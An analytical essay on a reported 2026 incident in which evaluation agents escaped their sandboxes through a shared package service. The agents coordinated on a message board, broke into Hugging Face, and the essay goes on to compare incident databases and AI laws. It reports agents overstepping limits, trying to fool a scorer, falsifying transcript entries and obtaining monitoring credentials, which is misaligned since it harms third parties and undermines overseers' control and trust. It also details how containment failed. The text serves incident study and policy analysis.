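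The most detailed of these documents is the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on why the agents acted as they did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove anything not already public.

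### The test and its missing safeguards

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It also ran the tests without the standing instructions and automatic reviews it uses in its products, and allowed some agents much more reasoning than customers can get.

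The agents were supposed to work alone, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct access to the internet. However, they could get software packages from an internal service that many sandboxes shared. Agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and to work with other agents. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with more safeguards.

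Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever given OpenAI a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%, and the creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% can't be solved in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

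### Warnings, intrusion and shutdown

The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file of its own to the shared service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
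| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service; responders discover the administrator access |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service and closes the weaknesses it has found |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
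| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert, and responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and then the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives, and finds the last running version on 29 July |

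The responders who investigated the 27 June alert knew that agents were using the service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders of the incident response did not know about the board or understand its importance. They treated the administrator access as a weakness to repair and approved a restart. Before Lion Air flight 610, the mechanics and crew similarly lacked information that the previous flight's captain had left out of his report.

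The repairs soon failed. The first test runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were on the public internet about three hours later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

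OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, which is no more than 6% if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. They had posted over 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90% took part in the attack.

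The agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and used login details that people had accidentally left on public websites. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four of its private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the network. Tech Policy Press described the reported data loss as "fairly benign" because it consisted of answers to a hacking benchmark, but the agents also took passwords and keys that could have given them access to much more.

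At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. When it announced the attack three days later, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

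OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. It discovered its own connection to the breach three days later, after finding stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials.

### Where the accounts disagree

The sources all give 11 to 13 July as the dates of the main intrusion, but they differ on some other dates. Wijk and colleagues give both 7 and 8 July as the start of the tests, perhaps because the first runs began late in the evening. They give their assigned period as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Nearly all of Wijk and colleagues' data comes from the shorter period.

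Hugging Face's record starts later than OpenAI's. According to Dubach, who summarises it on a personal website, Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. He also reports that the agents ran a command with full privileges on an outside company's sandbox at 04:01 that day. OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed access of this kind at 11:34. Each company reconstructed events from its own records, so small gaps are not surprising.

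A larger discrepancy affects the question of blame. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in its entry for 27 June, when on-call staff advised against stopping the test. Those figures describe a different message board, which agents created on 8 July after OpenAI wiped the earlier one. The staff made a bad decision on 27 June, but they did not have evidence of activity on that scale.

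### The case for failed containment

Much of this looks familiar to a security engineer. OpenAI had cut the sandboxes off from the internet but connected them to a service that could reach it. Dubach writes, "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." Many tests also shared login details for the service, so agents could leave notes for one another without breaking into anything. OpenAI concluded that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that old principles still apply, such as giving each program only the access it needs.

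OpenAI's remedies fit the view that the breach was a containment failure. High-risk agents now have to work behind two independent network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so a single weakness should not let them out. OpenAI is also building a tool that would let responders halt every test of a given type at once. Neither measure depends on knowing what the agents wanted. Similarly, a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus assumes that it will spread if it can, and investigators of a leak examine the seals.

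The number of agents made containment harder, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out on any given day. A single agent would need almost three years on average. With 1,200 agents working independently, the chance that at least one finds a way out in a day is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

The message board then makes the discovery available to all the agents. Engineers can design for this only if they know that the agents will look for a way out and share what they find. OpenAI had not expected agents in separate tests to cooperate. A safety engineer would call that a wrong assumption about the system, like Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct each MCAS movement.

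### The case against the word "rogue"

Nguyen and colleagues think that words such as "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" give AI companies an excuse. Their November 2026 article accompanies a report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, in which they analyse the breach in terms of "AI model hazards". They use this term for conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards, for which a company can be held to account.

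Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from 26 May, when an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access, to 29 July, when the company found the last running version of the model. During that time, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, and the company restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. They add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes. They argue that a model's outputs reflect human decisions, not any intent of its own, and that nothing suggests the agents could not be controlled. An official who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did could therefore end up arguing the company's case.

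The warning about blame is sound. After the death in Tempe, the operator of Uber's test car took much of the blame for a system that her employer had designed. Blaming an AI agent would be even more convenient, since it can't give evidence or sue.

Attributing the model's outputs to human decisions doesn't show which decision mattered, since the same can be said of every machine. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Managers decided to restart the tests, but other people at OpenAI had decided what to reward during the model's training. An inquiry that ignored the model's behaviour could miss those training decisions.

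Misalignment is a useful excuse only if people think of it as bad luck. If it comes from training, the company that trained the model is responsible, as a manufacturer is responsible for a bad design.

### What containment leaves unexplained

Alignment researchers reply that a flaw in containment explains how the agents got out but not why they were trying to. METR made a version of this argument in July, before its staff had seen the data. According to The Decoder, it proposed that investigators of such incidents ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. OpenAI came to accept part of this argument and, CyberScoop reported, concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

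The agents' instructions support the reply. They limited each agent to the specified weakness, with a warning that it would fail if it used any other method. The task didn't mention Hugging Face. Human contractors with the same instructions and an impossible assignment might have been tempted to cheat, but most would have reported that the job couldn't be done rather than break into another company.

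Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were more interested in the scorer, the program that would grade their work, than in solutions. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not even have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents looking for solutions.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents could cheat on any task by working out the correct flag without doing the task. However, they had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they got the flag. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how it worked.

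OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so the attack was unnecessary even as a way to cheat.

The evidence for this motive comes mainly from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives, so the figures add up to more than 100.

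| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could reach | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the two categories overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read. The ranking is therefore a reasonable but imprecise estimate. If the scorer was the main target,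 better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

There is stronger evidence that the agents recognised they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found many statements to that effect, and no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

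Ethical objections sometimes changed what the agents did. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. A third objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the email was never sent. Such cases were rare, however. No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and at most six considered it.

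Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. That is compatible with the transcripts, since an agent can act cautiously while breaking into a system.

### Where the aims came from

OpenAI's training had partly set the agents' aims. The company searched its training records and found that it had been rewarding similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received full reward, which made the model more likely to do something similar. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

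This is an example of goal misspecification, and the cooperation may have a similar origin. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they extended this habit to unofficial channels.

The conditions behind the breach look less rare than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. But OpenAI's chronology shows that in May, agents with tasks they couldn't complete were already trying to get around the same barriers and leaving each other notes. Tech Policy Press also mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems to find answers to an impossible benchmark. People will keep giving agents impossible tasks by mistake, because it is often hard to know in advance which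 tasks are impossible.

One result supports a simpler remedy. In tests after the breach, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. Similarly, clear instructions removed most or all of the resistance in the shutdown tests. The result suggests that the agents had no fixed tendency to break into systems.

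The experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI ran them on its own models. A hundredfold reduction might also be too little for agents that share what they learn. If it had applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and a single agent found the method that first caused Hugging Face's systems to fail.

### Did the agents resist being stopped?

The answer is different for containment and for shutdown.

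Attempts to contain the agents failed. OpenAI closed the known weaknesses on 5 and 6 July, but agents found new ones. When Hugging Face's automatic defences blocked them, they looked for ways around those defences. This goes well beyond what MCAS could do, because nobody had programmed a list of alternative routes. It is less clear that the agents were responding to people who wanted to stop them. The agents of 8 July were new runs that had not experienced the repairs, though their model had been in training while the earlier message board existed. They seem mostly to have treated barriers as part of the problem they had to solve.

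Responders succeeded in shutting down the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 and had blocked all new ones by the following day. OpenAI's report does not describe any attempt by the agents to prevent this. The agents also did not resist when Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. One agent inferred that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait.

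Some agents volunteered to end their own runs so that the group could test what would happen if an agent's assigned target crashed. The agent that tried it would almost certainly fail its task. In one exchange, a coordinator told an agent to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and the agent went ahead. Such behaviour is good evidence against a survival instinct, but it does not refute the argument that agents have instrumental reasons to resist shutdown. Bostrom had already suggested that software might place little value on any one copy if others with the same goal kept running.

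The successful shutdown is less reassuring because agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool during the five and a half hours between the alert and the response. There is no evidence that they used these credentials to hide, but a system with that access might be able to.

The agents also worked on falsifying records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found fake entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. They wrote very little about deceiving people. But investigators relied on the same transcripts, so a technique for fooling the scorer could also fool them.

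The breach did not come close to loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. Nguyen and colleagues are right that people could stop the agents, but OpenAI did not do so for eight weeks because the people who saw the signs either did not recognise what they meant or did not act on them. "Rogue" is accurate if it means that the agents knowingly did something that nobody had ordered and their instructions ruled out, but misleading if it suggests that they had permanently escaped human control.

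The broad definition covers the whole event. The engineering definition easily covers the shared service, the ignored alert and the restart, and it can treat the faulty rewards as a design error. It is less clear whether the narrow definition applies. An early shutdown would have kept the agents from reaching their goal, and they had some of the skills needed to interfere with a shutdown, but they did not try. A supporter of a narrow field could reasonably study the breach as a near miss.

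### Other failed tests, and a model that OpenAI held back

AI companies other than OpenAI have had similar problems. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents leaving their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during Anthropic's security tests.

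Anthropic, Meta and Google attributed incidents of their own to misconfigured tests. Misconfiguration can fully explain an incident if it gives an agent a real target that the agent mistakes for part of the exercise, because the agent is then following its instructions as it understands them. It does not fully explain the attack on Hugging Face, since many of the agents recognised that they had gone beyond the exercise.

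Better sandboxes also can't solve the problem once a model is on sale, because customers want agents that can use the internet and log in to real services. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision fits the alignment researchers' view better than the containment view, because OpenAI was judging how the model would behave when it was able to exceed that scope.

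### The official inquiries

Nguyen and colleagues report that by 3 November 2026, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general were looking into the breach. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had their own inquiries, and the California attorney general had served a subpoena.

These officials may be able to answer questions that Wijk and colleagues could not. The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response and how the behaviour arose in training. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of all three. An inquiry with legal powers could ask for the messages behind the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, and for the training records that OpenAI has so far only summarised.

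## Where incident databases and laws draw the line

Editors of AI incident databases have to accept or reject each report, and legislators have to specify which events a company must disclose. Both need written definitions that work for cases as different as a jammed car door and the Hugging Face breach.

### The rules of the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems reportedly caused harm or nearly did. It opened in November 2020. Four years later it held more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The project copies the aviation industry's practice of recording past failures so that others can avoid them. Aviation has clear definitions, but the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that no clear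 line separates algorithms from intelligence. The editors therefore rely on rules that they expand as they meet new cases.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the database's current rules, which date from 1 October 2026. It defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The word "alleged" means that the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on every fact.

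Editors check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The AI does not have to be the sole or main cause, but editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a company collects employee data to train a model and leaks it through badly configured access controls, they exclude the leak because AI was only the reason for collecting the data.

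Atherton and McGregor count as AI any machine capability that people commonly associate with human intelligence, such as perception, prediction or reasoning. An AI system can also include the sensors, fixed rules, mechanical parts and human operators around that capability. An event can therefore qualify as an AI incident even if the failure was in one of these other parts, as long as an AI capability helped cause the harm.

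A near harm is an event that could easily have hurt someone if something outside the system had not prevented it. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. The rules also normally exclude model errors confined to testing. If OpenAI's sandboxes had contained its agents in July 2026, the agents' attempts to get out would probably not have qualified, even though alignment researchers would have wanted to know about them.

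The threshold for harm is low. An unjustified account suspension or a legal filing that someone had to correct can qualify. Complaints about a chatbot outage, even in the thousands, do not qualify by themselves, because inconvenience is not harm. Deliberate misuse counts too, even when the AI tool worked as its makers designed it. The guide treats misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to analyse an incident, which suits cases such as the 2025 espionage campaign. This approach is close to the broad definition of AI safety.

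### Risks without an event, and events without edges

Two years after the AI Incident Database launched, its editors had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet led to a specific event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second class for these reports, the "issue", which is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. For example, one report described how small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning software, and they classified it as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

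The second class has a practical advantage for reporting laws. A company may be unsure whether an event qualifies as an incident that the government would penalise it for failing to disclose. McGregor and colleagues suggest it could report the event first, perhaps with a waiver of penalties, and leave the classification until later.

Their hardest example concerns facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints run by Israeli security forces. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but none described a known misidentification. Editors could have treated the system's existence as a privacy violation, but the people operating the checkpoints might have imposed the same harms without the software, in which case the causal test would fail. Listing the reports as an issue keeps them available without deciding whether the system caused those harms.

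Paeth and colleagues later described three kinds of event that are hard to record, including those with no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to affect decisions, and the harm continued long afterwards because many children went into foster care. Editors also had to choose whether to record the whole scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate one.

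Other events happen repeatedly. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and gives harmful advice in one of every million, that makes 10 harmful conversations a day, or 3,650 a year, nearly five times the number of incidents in the database in 2024. The editors can attach such repeats to the first incident as "variants", which are further events with the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

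Harm can also spread so thinly across a society that it is hard to see in any one person, as may happen when a recommendation system amplifies misinformation. The editors include such cases but find them the hardest to analyse and compare. The number of entries depends on many choices about what to combine, so it is a poor measure of how much harm AI causes.

### MCAS, car doors and Hugging Face in the database

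The Lion Air crash is one of the first entries in the AI Incident Database. The entry, *Incident 3*, lists Boeing as the alleged developer and deployer of an AI system. According to a note in the entry, it is unclear whether MCAS used machine learning or just "sophisticated rules". The Ethiopian crash appears as an unreviewed variant.

MCAS followed fixed rules, so it probably does not count as AI under the 2026 guide, although the crash easily meets the tests for causation and harm. The crash's inclusion seems to reflect its similarity to AI accidents more than the technology involved.

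The AI Incident Database's *Tesla* page lists mainly crashes that involved Autopilot or similar features. It also includes an entry about factory robots that performed poorly and left production 500 cars a week short of its target. No entry on the page concerns a door latch, though the database could hold one under another heading.

The AI Incident Database does include a case from another carmaker. In October 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 Ultra crashed and caught fire in Chengdu, and bystanders could not open its doors to rescue the driver, who died. *Incident 1232* gives two grounds for including the crash: the automated driving system reportedly failed, and so did the "sensor-dependent" door handles.

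The evidence for the first ground looks weak. Autoblog's *Xiaomi’s Fatal Crash Exposes a Deadly Door Design Problem* (2025), one of the three reports attached to the entry, describes door handles that needed electrical power and does not mention automated driving. Another, by CNBC, reports that the car collided with a sedan and that police suspected the driver was drunk. If he was driving the car himself, AI did not help cause the crash. The second ground would not be enough, because a door handle that depends on a sensor is not AI.

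The Hugging Face breach fits the rules much better. The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1604, dated 11 July 2026, and names GPT-5.6 Sol, an unreleased OpenAI model and the ExploitGym tasks among the systems involved. The database gives a separate number to one of Anthropic's failed tests, in which a research model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into a real company's application. That model reportedly stopped when it identified its target as real, but many of OpenAI's agents did not.

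### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD published its own definitions in OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), a paper meant to inform a common framework for reporting. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* repeats them. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

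1. injury or damage to people's health
2. disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
3. violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
4. harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to such an incident. The OECD's definitions differ from the AI Incident Database's mainly on close calls. Suppose a criminal imitates a customer's voice with AI, and a bank employee stops the customer from sending money. This counts as an incident in the database because it was a near harm, but under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard unless the customer suffered some other harm, such as distress.

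Paeth and colleagues planned to align their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but this difference would remain. The OECD's term also excludes some things that safety engineers call hazards, such as a car latch without power, because they involve no AI system.

The OECD's monitor applies the definitions to news stories with very little human judgement. Software collects news events tagged with AI-related topics, and language models label each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles about the event, and the most common label becomes the final one. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. The final label can therefore depend on how journalists wrote about an event as well as on what happened.

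Each OECD entry includes an AI-generated explanation, which the OECD warns readers not to report as its official view. The explanations are inconsistent about what counts as AI. Tesla's 2026 recall in China covered the cars' driver-monitoring system and door handles. OECD's *Tesla Recalls Nearly Three Million Cars in China* (2026) classifies the monitoring problem as an AI incident but excludes the door handles because they do not involve AI.

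By contrast, OECD's *Tesla Software Update Traps User in Car During Extreme Heat* (2024) attributes to AI a software update during which a woman could not open her car's doors or windows. It bases this on Teslas containing AI for driving and "software management", but gives no evidence that any AI controlled the lock. Atherton and McGregor warn their own editors against a similar mistake, classifying an event as an AI incident merely because an AI company is involved.

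The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) treats the plane's MCAS software as AI because it "makes automated decisions based on sensor data", a description that would also fit a thermostat.

The monitor has at least three entries for the Hugging Face breach. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) calls it a malfunction during testing. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) emphasises harm to property and organisational assets. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) describes both misuse and malfunction, and dates the attack to 22 July, nine days after it ended. A researcher counting entries would count this breach at least three times in the monitor and once in the AI Incident Database.

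### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies only to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Foundation models are those that developers train on broad data for a wide range of tasks.

The central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

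1. It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Only the third item concerns control in the narrow definition's sense. The first covers misuse, so California's legislators limited the field by the size of the harm and the type of technology, not by whether the system stays under human control. The second depends on how much people supervise the system. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people made only a few important decisions in each operation. If such a campaign had caused $2 billion in damage, a court would have had to decide whether those decisions were "meaningful" oversight.

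Whether an incident meets the thresholds also depends on the technology involved. Each of the two 737 MAX crashes killed more than 50 people, but neither involved a frontier model.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

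1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

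The amount of harm required varies widely. Loss of control qualifies if it causes one injury, and the deception clause requires no harm. That clause is closest to alignment researchers' concerns because the model's behaviour alone counts as a warning.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control". If the term has the strict meaning used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the third clause would apply only to an extraordinary event. If it has its everyday meaning, the clause could apply to an agent that ignored an operator for ten minutes and injured someone.

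### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would also have required developers to report some events that had not caused such harm, such as a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

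Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments replaced most of these definitions with ones modelled on California's but kept a reporting deadline of 72 hours, much shorter than California's. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

The original clause on autonomous behaviour was simpler to apply than California's deception clause because it did not require showing that a model had deceived its developer. It was also potentially very broad, since even an agent that tidied a folder without being asked would be acting other than at a user's request. Excluding such harmless cases depended heavily on the requirement to show increased risk.

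### The EU's AI Act and the treatment of vehicles

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
3. the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
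4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's list of harms resembles the OECD's but sets a higher threshold. A scratched car might count as harm to property under the OECD's definition but not as serious harm under the Act. Paeth and colleagues point out that both texts define incidents by the resulting harm. Neither definition depends on whether the system resisted anyone, and one death is enough to meet either.

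The Act defines an AI system in nearly the same way as the OECD. However, its introductory recitals exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", a description that fits both MCAS and a latch controller well.

An AI system that is a safety component of a car can be high-risk under the Act, but most of the Act's requirements, including the general duty to report serious incidents, do not apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules under existing vehicle-approval laws. The Act treats civil aviation similarly. The EU thus accepts that a driverless car contains AI but leaves its safety mainly to existing car regulators, which is roughly what supporters of the engineering definition would recommend.

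The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four systemic risks that providers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

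The code describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible sources it lists include misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The code's definition is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the loss need not be permanent or extremely costly to reverse. OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it had not been able to direct them reliably.

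### Software in the EU's liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. "Product" now expressly includes software, whether it is built into a device or supplied separately. This includes AI systems, but the directive covers software whether or not it counts as AI. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

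A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. A court must presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity would make it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but it could still help someone injured by a machine-learning system that its makers can't fully explain.

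The test is well suited to car doors. In the United States, NHTSA declined to investigate a Tesla door release that worked but that people might not find. A European court would not need a broken part to rule the release defective, because a passenger may be entitled to expect a way out that is easy to see in a fire.

The directive is also narrow in that only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property that people use exclusively for their profession and data they use for professional purposes. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company has to rely on other laws.

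### From AI safety to AI security in Britain

A government can also move the boundary by changing an institution's remit. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to commit cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

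The announcement fits the shift from "safety" to "security" that Krueger described, and it removed topics that Yudkowsky wanted to keep separate from extinction. It is less clear how much of the work changed. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would stay the same. The institute has continued to fund and carry out research on loss of control, which does not fit the usual meaning of "security", since there may be no human attacker. The new name therefore covers both catastrophic misuse and systems that resist their operators, but leaves out most of what AI ethics researchers study.

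### The texts applied to three cases

The table applies each text to a fixed-rule door latch that traps someone in a burning car, a death caused by a commercial driverless car, and the Hugging Face breach. The results are an interpretation, not legal rulings, and don't account for where each event happened or whether the text was in force at the time.

| Text | Car door | Driverless car | Hugging Face breach |
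|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incident | No. No AI capability helped to cause the harm. | Yes. An AI system contributed to a death. | Yes. AI agents broke into a company's systems. |
| OECD: incident | No. There is no AI system. | Yes. A person died. | Yes, if stolen data and credentials count as harm to property. |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | No. There is no frontier model. | Normally no. Driving software is not a general-purpose model. | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, and no known loss approaches $1 billion. The deception clause is arguable. |
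| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025: safety incident | No. There is no frontier model. | Normally no. Driving software is not a general-purpose model. | Probably. Agents acted without a user's request, but someone must show increased risk of critical harm. |
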